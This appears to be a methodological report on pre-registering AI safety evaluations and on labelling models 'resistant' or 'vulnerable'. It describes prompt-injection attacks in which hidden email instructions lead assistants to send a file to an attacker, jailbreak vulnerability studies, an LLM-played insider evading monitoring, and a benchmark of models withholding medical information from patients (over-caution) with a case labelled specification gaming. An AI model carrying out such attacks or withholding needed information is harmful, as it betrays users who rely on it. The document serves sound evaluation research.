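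Some designs can't be complete at the outset, because the right difficulty or sample size depends on a pilot. Vaccaro allows for this with staged decision rules, which state in advance what the researcher will do after each pilot result. In her example, the researcher lengthens the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switches to harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%. The design can then change after the pilot without the researcher making a new choice. Staged rules also help with PREP-Eval's late pilots, where "adjust as needed" is much looser than a numerical rule.

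### What to write down about the attacker

Vaccaro wrote the template for behavioural experiments, which usually have no attacker. A security evaluator needs several more entries, starting with a threat model, which describes who is attacking, what they want, and what they know and can do. *HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) gives a clear example. It simulates a company with 100 employees, all played by a language model, one of whom is secretly trying to steal information. This insider has an ordinary staff account and knows the company's norms, but doesn't know how its monitoring system is configured. The insider is told to behave cautiously in some conditions, and can't switch off the logs or change the monitoring scores in any of them. The paper also lists what the study leaves out, including outside hackers, dishonest administrators and insiders who work together.

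The attacker's budget and permitted adaptation belong in the plan too. A budget may be a number of attempts, a number of queries, a period of time or a sum of money. As the example of the ten models showed, the number of attempts alone can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Adaptation means changing the attack in response to what the model does. An evaluator can fix every attack before the test, allow revisions according to a written procedure, or let human attackers improvise within a time limit. Each of these measures something different, and the evaluator must say which one the attack success rate refers to. (Whether a fixed plan can do justice to attackers who keep adapting is a separate objection.)

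The success criterion defines what the attacker has to achieve. It is easiest to apply when a program can check it, for instance by looking for a marked file in the wrong place. When someone has to judge the content of an answer, the evaluator needs examples of what counts as success and a procedure for doubtful cases. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) registered one such procedure for a test of scientific reasoning. Two language models from different companies judged every answer. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers in any part of the study, a human reviewed all the disagreements and made the final decision. A security evaluator could use the same rule, but it would miss answers that both judges get wrong in the same way.

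An undefended baseline is the result of running the same attacks on the same system without the defence. If attacks succeed in 4% of runs against a defended model, the defence may be excellent, or the attacks may be so weak that they would have failed without it. Only the baseline can distinguish between these explanations. A second kind of baseline removes the attack and keeps everything else the same, which measures how often the harmful outcome occurs without an attacker. Ferrel registered a baseline of this kind, in which the company had no insider.

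Models can also disappear or change during a test, so the evaluator should say when a model will leave the comparison, what will replace it and what will happen to the runs already completed. Without a rule for replacements, an evaluator can look at the scores of several candidates before choosing one. Zhang's software compared the model identifier returned by the provider with the registered one after every call, and stopped the run if they differed. This catches a change of name or version, but not a change to the model that leaves the identifier the same.

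The last two entries are the category thresholds and the number of runs per model, which depend on each other. With 20 runs, models with attack success rates of 20% and 25% differ by only one successful run. Ferrel registered 20 runs for each of five conditions, and a rule that a valid run must reach the hundredth and last step with at least 9,500 logged events. Four of the 100 runs stopped early and failed that test. A fifth run was unusable because the script happened to dismiss the insider from the company before the observation period began, which is hard to foresee. Ferrel excluded that run from the relevant analyses and logged the exclusion as a deviation.

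### What each kind of record proves

A detailed plan does little to convince a sceptical reader who can't tell when the evaluator wrote it. Evaluators record their plans in several ways, which differ in how much an outsider can check.

| Record | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private file | Nothing, unless someone independent holds a copy | The date and the text |
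| Git commit | That the plan matches the version in the repository | The date, if only the owner controls the repository |
| Public hash | That the plan is the same text as when the hash appeared | That there were no earlier runs and no rival plans |
| AsPredicted | The date and the text, once the author publishes them | That there were no earlier runs and no rival plans |
| Open Science Framework | The date and a frozen copy of the text | That there were no earlier runs |
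| Registered report | The date, the text and the fact that reviewers approved it | That there were no earlier runs |

Git is the version-control system that most programmers use. Each commit carries a date, but the date comes from the computer that made the commit, and its user can set it to anything. The owner of a repository can also rewrite its history. Other people's copies or the hosting service's records may reveal these changes.

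Zhang tried to make silent edits impossible by adding a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same string. Zhang wrote the plan's hash into the file's header and marked the version with a git tag. Whenever someone tried to save a change, a program recalculated the hash and blocked the change if the result didn't match the hash in the header. If the plan turned out to have a flaw, Zhang would leave it unchanged and issue a new version with its own hash. These steps guard well against accidental or casual edits, but someone who controls the repository can change the plan and the hash together, then rewrite the history to hide both changes. To prevent this, the hash needs to be stored somewhere the plan's author cannot alter it.

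Publishing the hash solves that problem and keeps the plan secret, which is useful when it contains attacks that the evaluator doesn't want to circulate. After the test, the evaluator releases the plan, or shows it to an auditor, who calculates the hash and compares it with the published one. In a funding appeal on Manifund, the developer of a tool called PRML describes an automated version. The evaluator enters nine items, including the metric, the threshold and the dataset, and the tool hashes them and obtains a timestamp from an independent authority. Anyone can verify the record on their own computer. The developer says that this "proves the bar was locked first" but does not prove that the result is correct. The tool also cannot yet link the plan to evidence from the run it was written for.

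A hash doesn't show what an evaluator did before creating it. Suppose the evaluator of the ten models runs the whole test on Monday and notices a convenient gap in the scores at 25%. On Tuesday the evaluator writes a plan with 25% as the threshold and publishes its hash. On Wednesday the evaluator runs the test again and gets almost the same scores. The plan passes every check because it is older than Wednesday's data and nobody has altered it, even though the threshold came from Monday's results.

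An evaluator could also publish two hashes, one for a plan with a threshold of 10% and one for a plan with 25%, and later reveal only the plan that gave the better headline. Registries differ in how well they prevent this. AsPredicted asks a short set of questions and dates the answers, but authors can keep a registration private indefinitely. The Open Science Framework accepts longer plans and freezes a copy. Authors can hide a registration there for up to four years, so an abandoned rival plan registered there would eventually become public.

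Peer review makes it harder for evaluators to pre-register a study they have already run. Carro and colleagues point out that if reviewers or an oversight body ask for even minor changes to the plan, results already collected no longer fit it. This deters psychologists, who would have to recruit new participants, more than people testing language models, who can rerun the experiment with the changes in an afternoon and still benefit from having seen the first results.

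To account for earlier runs, Vaccaro's template has researchers report their pilot history and sign a statement that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher can lie in both, as Vaccaro concedes, but a specific false statement is riskier than silence, especially if the researcher has promised to release the raw outputs. Stronger evidence has to come from outside the evaluator's control. An independent body could withhold the test items until the plan is registered, or the evaluator could register a plan for unreleased models.

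### Decision rules in a study of 150 models

Two studies from 2026 show how such rules work in practice. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's weaknesses come from its training data or from chance events during training. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse.) For each of 25 sets of training data, they trained three models that differed only in the random seed of the initial training run. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, for 150 models in total. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. A model's vulnerability to a prompt was the share of its coherent answers that weren't refusals, and the researchers measured how closely these shares agreed between pairs of models.

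One part of the study compared models of three sizes, with twelve models at each size. The researchers pre-registered a requirement that every model have a mean vulnerability between 0.1 and 0.9 and a reliability of at least 0.7. The first condition excludes models that refuse almost everything or almost nothing, because their scores vary too little between prompts to compare. Reliability measures how well the scores from half of a model's answers match the scores from the other half, adjusted for the full 20 answers. If reliability were low, noise alone could make two models seem to have different weaknesses. All 36 models passed, with mean vulnerabilities from 0.462 to 0.805 and reliabilities from 0.822 to 0.951, so all three sizes stayed in the comparison. The requirement depends on how the models behave, but it is a fair way to decide which to include because it does not depend on whether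 their behaviour supports the hypothesis.

The researchers also fixed in advance what they would conclude from different results. In one experiment, they changed the safety-training data while keeping the initial training run the same, and predicted that the resulting models would still correlate above 0.811. That was the average for pairs that shared training data and safety data but came from different initial runs. They defined three bands:

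- Above 0.811, they would conclude that the initial run matters more than the safety data.
- Between 0.811 and the corresponding average for models with the new safety data, which turned out to be 0.788, they would conclude that part of the run's influence carries over.
- At or below that second average, they would limit their claim to models with the same safety data.

The correlation was 0.558, so they limited the claim. Without the bands, they could have pointed out that 0.558 is still a substantial correlation and called the prediction partly successful.

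The researchers' main finding contradicts another registered prediction, that the training data would affect which jailbreaks work at least as much as the initial run did. Models from the same run correlated at 0.984 on average. Changing the run but not the data lowered this to 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. Because the prediction is on record, readers can see that the researchers did not set out to find this result.

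A registered rule can still be badly designed. Chang and colleagues registered a prediction that two attack methods with similar success rates would swap rank from one model to another at least twice as often when the models came from different runs as when they came from the same run. The ratio was 3.1, which met the rule. But the researchers had chosen the pairs of methods using an average that included the models they were comparing, which inflated the rate for models from different runs. When they chose the pairs by the gap in success rates on a single model, the ratio fell to 1.5, below the registered minimum. They report both figures and label the second as an analysis chosen after seeing the data.

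Chang and colleagues also didn't always follow their own rules. They had registered that they would stop work if their safety training failed to reproduce another laboratory's results, and resume only after diagnosing the problem. The training failed to do so on one of seven sources of prompts, but they went on to train the models before finding the cause. They list this among 11 changes made after registration, alongside 11 analyses that they chose after seeing data. The list lets readers judge how much the decision to carry on matters, though it doesn't excuse it.

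### Frozen endpoints in a test of a security agent

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) tested part of an AI agent that looks for security flaws in software. Before the agent reports a flaw, a second model, the verifier, checks the evidence, and ordinary code enforces its verdict. Moutesidis compared ten runs with this stage to ten without it, all on a practice application deliberately filled with flaws. An earlier pilot of 15 runs had produced an impressive result that did not hold up under review, partly because Moutesidis had written the scoring rules after looking at the runs.

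For the second study, Moutesidis froze the design in a dated document before the first run. It fixed the order of the 20 runs, which a random procedure had shuffled, and five endpoints, meaning the outcomes that the study would measure:

- the number of findings the system marked as false before the report went out
- the number of reported flaws whose severity was lower than the evidence supported
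- the total number of findings reported
- the share of reported findings that were genuine, according to a model that couldn't see which group a run belonged to
- the share of 20 known flaws that the agent found

The first two endpoints were primary. Moutesidis predicted that the verifier would raise the first and the fourth, but planned to treat the fourth only as supporting evidence until people had checked the model's judgements. The plan made no prediction about the share of known flaws and set no margin for calling the groups equivalent on it. When the two groups didn't differ significantly on that share, Moutesidis therefore couldn't present the result as proof that the verifier has no downside.

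The exclusion rule allowed a run to be removed only for an infrastructure failure, meaning that a supporting service was unreachable at the start or the agent stopped before the first stage returned a run number. Another run from the same group would then be added to the end of the schedule. A rule like this is hard to abuse because the failure happens before the run has produced any findings. Moutesidis excluded no runs.

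The median number of findings marked as false was 2 with the verifier and 0 without it (one-sided p = .00003). Switching off the verifier was almost bound to lower this number, because the verifier does most of the marking. The share of genuine findings is more informative. Its median was 47.1% with the verifier and 35.3% without it (p = .0087), though this endpoint has not yet been checked by a human. Registration prevented Moutesidis from choosing the endpoint afterwards, but it could not ensure that the primary endpoint was a demanding test.

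One of the six deviations changed the prompts during the study. After the eleventh run, Moutesidis added a sentence forbidding a type of action that had twice changed far more of the practice database than intended. Both groups received the same sentence, and they differed on the first endpoint both before and after the change. A plan for testing an agent with real tools should allow safety changes like this one and require that they apply to every group at once.

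For a follow-up of 40 runs, Moutesidis registered a requirement that the full system keep at least 90% of the genuine findings, with 95% confidence. The system kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but the lower confidence bound was 87.5%, so Moutesidis reports that it missed the requirement. If the plan had not included a confidence level, the same data would have counted as a success.

### A specimen protocol for eight models

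In this fictional example, a team wants to know whether extra safety training protects email assistants against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. The team has two versions of each of four models, A to D, one with the extra training and one without.

| Entry | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The extra training lowers the attack success rate. |
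| Models | Eight exact identifiers, with the interface version, system prompt, temperature and token limit for each. |
| Earlier runs | We tried 12 attack emails on untrained model A. We have not tested any other version. |
| Threat model | The attacker can send one email to the user. The attacker knows what the assistant does but cannot see its system prompt or its replies. |
| Budget and adaptation | One attempt per email. We fix all emails in advance and do not revise them. |
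| Success criterion | The assistant sends a marked dummy file to the attacker's address. A program checks the log. |
| Baselines | The four untrained versions, and the same emails without the hidden instructions. |
| Runs | 200 different attack emails, once each, for every version. |
| Pilot rule | We first try 20 separate emails on the untrained versions. If the average success rate is below 10%, we use the stronger reserve set of emails. If it is above 90%, we use the weaker one. Nothing else changes. |
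| Failed calls | We retry network errors up to three times and never retry refusals. Blank or garbled replies count as failed attacks. |
| Doubtful runs | If the assistant sends only part of the file, two reviewers who cannot see the model's name decide. If they disagree, the attack counts as successful. |
| Lost models | If a provider withdraws or changes a version during the test, we replace both versions of that model with reserve model E and publish the incomplete results separately. We never drop a model because of its score. |
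| Categories | 0–28 successes: resistant. 29–51: borderline. 52–200: vulnerable. |
| Borderline models | They stay borderline in the abstract and in every table. They get no extra runs. |
| Headline result | The average fall in attack success rate across the four pairs. We will write that the training "reduces" attacks only if the fall is at least 10 percentage points and its 95% interval, from resampling the emails, excludes zero. |
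| Record | The plan goes on the Open Science Framework before the pilot. The attack emails stay private, and we publish their hash with the plan. |
| Final report | We list every deviation with its date, its reason, the results we had already seen and its effect on the headline. |

A model is borderline if a 95% interval around the success rate includes 20%. If 47 of the 200 emails succeed against trained model C, for example, the rate is 23.5% and the model is borderline. Under the plan, the team can't call it vulnerable or run another 200 emails in the hope that it turns out to be resistant. Running more emails only for models near a threshold would give those models a second chance that the others didn't get, and the team could stop as soon as it got the result it wanted.

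## How do evaluations sort models into categories?

In the specimen protocol, the extra training is a predictor category, while "resistant", "borderline" and "vulnerable" are outcome categories. If an evaluator moves a model between predictor categories after seeing the results, a link between training and safety can appear or disappear even though no measurement has changed. Outcome categories replace a measured rate with a label, which can depend on chance when there are few runs or the rate is near the cut-off.

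### A ranking registered before the test

Gringras (2026) registered a predictor in advance in *IatroBench*, a benchmark that measures whether models leave out medical information that a user needs. It includes 22 pairs of scenarios, and each pair presents the same clinical problem once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers for omission harm, from 0 (the user has a workable way forward) to 4 (the model refuses to engage). The "decoupling gap" is the score for the patient's version minus the score for the doctor's, so it is positive if the model left out more when answering the patient.

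Gringras used public information to rank six models by how much safety training they had received, and registered the ranking before the main data collection. Gringras hypothesised that the gap would grow with the rank.

| Registered rank | Model | Decoupling gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least safety training) | Llama 4 Maverick | +0.38 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.37 |
| 3 | Mistral Large | +0.18 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.31 |
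| 5 | GPT-5.2 | −0.52 (excluded) |
| 6 (most) | Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.65 |

The rank correlation was 0.10 (one-sided p = 0.475), which does not support the hypothesis. The test was also very weak. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and only the registered order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours in it would give a p-value below .05. A separate test also failed to show that the correlation was close to zero.

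The plan excluded GPT-5.2 from this test because it often returned blank answers to doctors, which count as the worst possible omission. With the published gaps, including GPT-5.2 and its blank answers would give a correlation of −0.09. Dropping only the blank answers would change the model's gap to +0.41 and the correlation to 0.49. None of these values is significant, but without the exclusion rule, an evaluator could have described the trend as absent or as promising.

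Registering the ranking in advance did not ensure that it was correct. AI companies do not publish a common measure of safety training, and Gringras's stated reason for placing Mistral third is "European safety philosophy". The hypothesis may have failed because safety training does not widen the gap, or because the models were ranked in the wrong order.

### "Reasoning", "frontier" and "open"

Many predictor categories are everyday labels that sound more definite than they are. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares four reasoning models with three non-reasoning ones, and puts both versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss in the reasoning group. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) calls gpt-oss a "hybrid-reasoning" model. That term usually means the user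 can switch reasoning on or off. The paper extends it to gpt-oss because the user can choose low, medium or high effort. Both descriptions are reasonable, so an evaluator could cite either to justify a grouping.

The groups may differ only in degree. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning mostly use reasoning behaviours that their base models (the versions before that training) already had, and that they learn when to use them. A comparison is easier to interpret when both models share a base, as the "think" and "instruct" versions of OLMo 3.1 do in the comparison of seven models, because the label then marks a known difference in training. A gap between gpt-oss and Llama could have almost any cause.

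"Frontier" usually refers to capability and "open" to access, yet evaluators often treat them as opposites. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) divides 22 models into 12 closed-source "frontier" systems and 10 open-source models. The frontier group ranges from GPT-4.0 to GPT-5.2. The open group includes OLMo, whose developer publishes the training data, and Llama, whose developer publishes the weights but not the data. Five of the open models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so size could explain why the open group describes its own character less coherently. Five of the ten are Qwen models from Alibaba, so the group provides fewer than ten independent examples.

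### How moving one model creates a finding

Suppose an evaluator tests five reasoning models and three other models, and finds that four of the reasoning models are vulnerable and none of the others are. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this unusual if the grouping had nothing to do with vulnerability. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight models are vulnerable. In 5 of these, all four are reasoning models. In another 5, all three of the other models are vulnerable, which is just as unlikely. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/70, or 0.14.

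The evaluator now notices that the one unaffected model in group A has adjustable reasoning effort, and moves it to group B. Group A then contains the four vulnerable models and group B the four unaffected ones. Only one of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into these groups gives this split, and one other gives the reverse, so p falls to 2/70, or 0.03. The evaluator can now report that reasoning models are significantly more vulnerable, although no model has behaved differently.

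In a small panel, moving one model to another category can make a result significant. If four of eight models are vulnerable, a five–three split can never give a p-value below 0.14, and an even split is significant only if it separates the vulnerable models perfectly from the rest, which gives 0.03. A single exception can therefore decide whether the result is significant, so the evaluator has a strong incentive to re-examine that model's label and little reason to re-examine the seven that fit. Changing the label may still be right, but 0.03 is then no longer the probability that the test was meant to calculate.

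The test also treats the eight models as independent. If the four vulnerable ones come from one developer and share most of their training, they are closer to one observation than to four. An evaluator can avoid the regrouping problem by registering a list that assigns every model to a group by name, and can reduce the problem of shared training by choosing pairs of models that differ only in the property under study.

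### Cut-offs and borderline cases

Outcome categories need a cut-off, and any cut-off separates models that are nearly identical. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical benchmark on which a score above 25% is cause for concern. Hardly anyone would call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% risky, and a score without a margin of error doesn't help decide which category a model belongs in.

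The result can also depend on whether the estimate alone or its whole interval has to meet the cut-off, as in Moutesidis's follow-up study. Gringras predicted that every model would have almost no commission harm, meaning harm from what a model says, and set the limit at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The registered rule applied this limit to the upper bound of the interval, and three of the six models passed. If only the average counted, DeepSeek would pass too, because its average was 0.48 with an interval up to 0.58.

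Individual answers can be borderline as well. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open-weight models 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. A language-model judge labelled every response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts received different labels in different runs. The unstable prompts were concentrated in certain subjects. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

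Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of its responses and partly in another 10.9%, so whether it exceeds a 10% cut-off depends on how the evaluator counts partial compliance.

### How many runs a label needs

A model that fails in 10% of runs has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of passing ten independent runs, and one that fails in 20% of runs has an 11% chance. Ten clean runs are therefore weak evidence that a model is resistant.

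The usual way to calculate a margin of error conceals this. It takes the observed rate *p*, and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of runs. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out, the margin shrinks to zero when *p* is 0, as if ten clean runs proved that the model never fails. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for 95% confidence uses *z* = 1.96 in

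[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With no failures, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²).

| Clean runs | Chance if the true failure rate is 10% | Chance if it is 20% | Wilson 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| 20 | 12% | 1% | 16% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | practically 0 | 4% |

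Bringing the upper bound below 10% takes 35 clean runs, and bringing it below 5% takes 73. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results from 15 to 100 items. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

The errors add up across a panel. Suppose an evaluator tests thirty models ten times each and labels a model "resistant" if it passes all ten runs. Fifteen of the models never fail, and the other fifteen fail in 10% of runs. All of the first fifteen get the label, and so do about five of the others. A quarter of the twenty "resistant" models are therefore no safer than the ten labelled "vulnerable". If another team repeats the ten runs, three or four of those five will probably fail at least once and change category. Readers might then suspect that the provider had changed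 the models or that one team had made a mistake, when the only cause is chance. With 40 runs per model, the expected number of wrong labels falls from five to about 0.2.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. Repeating one prompt 40 times shows how reliably the model handles that prompt, but shows little about how it handles others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate has a larger margin of error because the questions are a sample. Calling a model "resistant to prompt injection" is a claim about the wider population.

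### Choosing models because they failed

An evaluator who wants to test a defence against an attack needs models that the attack works on, so they may screen a large group and keep the ones that fail. Suppose thirty models each have a 50% chance of failing any run. The evaluator screens each model ten times and keeps those that fail at least seven times. About five models will qualify, with an average failure rate of 74% in the screening. The evaluator then adds a defence that does nothing and tests the five again. Their average failure rate drops to around 50%, so the defence seems to have cut failures by about a third. This is regression to the mean. Retesting the five models without the defence, alongside the defended test, would reveal it.

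Screening also limits how far the results apply. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), a security study, tested defences on nine models that had all carried out the attack in screening. Its conclusions are therefore limited to those models. The share of vulnerable models in such a panel cannot be used to estimate the share among all models.

The same applies to test items. Gringras kept a medical scenario only if it had triggered excessive caution in at least four models during the pilots. In the finished benchmark, 30.7% of the scores showed an omission harm of 2 or more. Gringras states that such figures apply only to scenarios of this kind, so they don't measure how often models fail ordinary patients.

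### Naming a cause when only behaviour was measured

An evaluator might call a model a "detector" because it did not follow hidden instructions in an email. But the attack success rate is zero whether the model recognised the attack, skipped that part of the email, failed to operate the tool for sending files, or ran out of tokens. Readers will expect a detector to catch other attacks too, whereas a model that could not operate the tool may become vulnerable as soon as its developer fixes that problem. To justify the name, the evaluator would need further evidence, such as whether the model flags hidden instructions and leaves harmless ones alone. Leong, who uses "detector" for some models, cautions that the study's automatic tags are "descriptive labels, not independent evidence of mechanism".

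In the main run of *IatroBench*, GPT-5.2 returned 86 blank answers. The software labelled 85 of them "content-filtered" because the model had used more than 100 tokens without producing any text. All 85 had used the full allowance of 2,048 tokens, so the model may have run out before it began to write. Gringras did not record the provider's reason for ending each response and so cannot tell which explanation is right.

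Gringras also sorts models by the presumed cause of their omissions. Llama 4 scored badly with both patients (2.53) and doctors (2.15), which Gringras labels "incompetence". Opus did much better with doctors (0.45) than with patients (1.10), which Gringras labels "specification gaming", meaning that the model satisfies the letter of its training at the expense of the purpose. Gringras acknowledges that the design can tell these patterns apart but cannot establish what produces them. Even the pattern is uncertain for Opus, which was scoring its own answers. When an independent judge scored them, Opus's gap was only 0.06, while Llama 4's was 0.83. A label such as "larger omissions for patients, as scored by Opus" would be clumsier but would describe only what the study measured.

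### Reporting rates instead of labels

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by reporting each model's failure rate with an interval. Readers can see that "0 of 10, 95% interval 0 to 28%" and "1 of 10, 2 to 40%" are similar results, while the labels "resistant" and "vulnerable" make them look like opposites. Readers can also apply a cut-off that suits their own use. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests fixing the width of the interval in advance and adding runs until each model reaches it. Unlike giving extra runs only to models near a threshold, this means stopping when the estimate is precise enough, whichever side of the threshold it falls on.

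A hierarchical model estimates all the rates together, on the assumption that the models' true rates come from a common distribution. It estimates that distribution from the whole panel and pulls each model's estimated rate towards the average, most strongly for models with few runs. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version for pass/fail data, the beta-binomial model.

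In the example of thirty models above, the true failure rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Using a beta distribution with that average and spread has the same effect as giving every model 18 extra runs containing 0.9 failures. A model with no failures in ten runs then gets an estimate of 0.9/28, or 3%, instead of 0. A model with two failures gets 2.9/28, or 10%, instead of 20%. This is almost exactly its true rate, since every model in the example that can fail does so 10% of the time. The evaluator has to fit the distribution to all thirty models. Fitting it to the twenty "resistant" ones alone would put every estimate close to zero, because the selection has already removed the failures.

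*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that those that ignore how the data are grouped can produce spurious differences between models. It also notes that hierarchical statistical models are still largely absent from AI evaluation. One reason is that they require more assumptions, as NIST acknowledges, though evaluators can check some of these against the data. For example, it is a poor assumption that all the systems in a panel come from a common distribution if they are of very different kinds.

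Rates with intervals are also harder to read than categories. An abstract has room for "Twelve of twenty models are resistant" but not for twenty rates and their intervals. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, leaves the error bars out of its main chart "to improve legibility" and puts them in an appendix. Hierarchical estimates are even harder to follow, because a reader who sees two failures in ten runs and an estimate of 10% cannot check the estimate by dividing two by ten. Luettgau and colleagues rate their own method as harder to set up than a conventional test and about as hard to interpret.

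As a compromise, Arawjo's software draws each interval as a bar that fades towards the ends, with no central dot that readers might take as the answer. It also groups models into "rank bands" when their results don't clearly differ. The bands are still categories, but they depend on the uncertainty in the results rather than a fixed cut-off. Some borderline cases remain. If model B is indistinguishable from both A and C, but A and C clearly differ, the evaluator needs a rule for where B belongs.

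## When is it legitimate to change a model's category after seeing the results?

After data collection had begun, Gringras reclassified a whole benchmark from a safety test to a control. A change like this can correct a mistake or create a finding that the data do not support, and the evaluator's reason may sound equally good in both cases.

### Why a label might need to change

The case for flexibility begins with the premise that evaluators often don't know which categories will be useful before they test. Suppose an email assistant in the specimen protocol doesn't send the marked file to the attacker, but attaches it to a draft and asks the user to approve the draft. The registered rule counts this as a failed attack because the file never left the account, but a user who approves drafts without reading them would send the file. The team had no category for this behaviour because nobody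 had seen it before.

A wrong label also misleads the people who rely on it. If Gringras had kept the name "sycophancy" for questions about AI facts, readers would have mistaken a model's lack of knowledge for a tendency to flatter users.

A fixed scheme can preserve an error. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which researchers register a test that assumes normally distributed data and follow the plan exactly, although the data are not normally distributed. At some significance levels, the test gave more false positives than it should. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* (Rubin, 2024) suggests that registration may make such errors harder to correct, because researchers who have committed to a method may be less open to criticism of it.

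These premises are good reasons to correct the label, but they don't establish whether a statistical test that uses the corrected label is as reliable as one planned in advance.

### Why the new label may mislead

Someone who changes a model's category after seeing the results usually knows which category would help their claim. Physicists have long worried about this problem. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) recounts how Luis Alvarez noticed that a group claiming to have discovered free quarks had corrected its raw data and chosen which runs to accept. He suggested that the group make such decisions without seeing how they affected the result, and the group published no further results on free quarks.

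With only a few models, an evaluator can also easily find a scheme that fits. Suppose four of eight models are vulnerable, and the evaluator looks at ten properties that each divide the models four and four but are unrelated to vulnerability or to each other. Any one property has a 2 in 70 chance of separating the vulnerable models perfectly from the rest. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − (68/70)^10, or about 25%.

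The last objection is that an evaluator can't test a category on the data that suggested it. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, generated random data with no real groups, used an algorithm to sort them into three clusters, and tested whether the clusters differed. The ordinary test found differences far too often because the algorithm had already put similar values together. If there are two real groups and the researcher asks for three, the algorithm may also split one of them in half. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) shows a case where the two halves have very different sample averages, although they come from the same population.

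This objection has exceptions. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, gives the example of searching a complete DNA database for a criminal. The same match identifies the suspect and is the evidence against them. The evidence is still strong, because the test would almost certainly have excluded an innocent person. Mayo also worked out what kind of car had dented her 1976 Camaro by looking for a tail fin that fitted the dent. In both cases, a match would be extremely unlikely if the conclusion were false. A property that separates eight models is much weaker evidence, because an evaluator with ten properties to try has a 25% chance of finding one that does.

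### Validity and severity

Mayo calls this severity. A claim passes a severe test if the results would very probably have fit it less well had it been false. Severity is different from validity, which here means that the test measures what the conclusion is about and that the test's assumptions hold.

The same change can make a measure more valid and a test less severe. Counting the draft emails as successful attacks would make the score a more valid measure of the danger to users. But if the evaluator decides to count them after noticing that only the untrained models leave drafts, the claim that training helps becomes easier to support, so the test is less severe.

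Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that not every deviation is a fault, because deviations can raise a test's severity as well as lower it, and can also raise validity. Lakens discusses five situations in which researchers may deviate: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the discovery that a background hypothesis was false. According to Rubin, Lakens wants other researchers to judge the effect on severity by asking which other analyses would have been defensible and what they would have shown.

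Rubin has two objections. One is that Lakens justifies pre-registration by appealing to the philosopher Karl Popper but uses Mayo's concept of severity. Popper defined severity as

P(*e* given *h* and *b*) / P(*e* given *b*)

where *e* is the evidence, *h* the hypothesis and *b* the background knowledge. The formula takes no account of when the researcher thought of *h*. Popper did require that the evidence be improbable on background knowledge alone, and that an accepted rival theory predict something else, but other scientists can judge both without seeing a plan. This defence is of limited use to an evaluator who has just found a property that separates eight models, since there is rarely an accepted rival theory that predicts a different split.

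Rubin's other objection accepts Mayo's concept of severity and applies Gelman and Loken's argument about forking paths to deviations from the plan. If a plan allows sensible deviations, different data would have prompted different deviations, and nobody can say how many. The error rate is then unknown, as it would be without a plan, so Rubin concludes that such a plan makes severity no easier to judge. This is convincing when the new analysis replaces the registered one. But if the evaluator always reports the registered result as well, later additions don't affect that result's error rate.

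Devezer and colleagues doubt that the labels "confirmatory" and "exploratory" carry any evidential weight. They find at least three incompatible definitions of a confirmatory analysis: any formal test, any pre-registered test, or any test that achieves its stated error rate. In their view, only the error rate matters, and it depends on whether the calculation accounts for how the researcher used the data. In one simulation, researchers saw which of two groups had the larger median, predicted that this group would be larger, and tested the prediction on the same data. With an ordinary calculation, the false-positive rate was double the stated rate at some significance levels. When the calculation accounted for the choice of direction, the rate was correct even without pre-registration.

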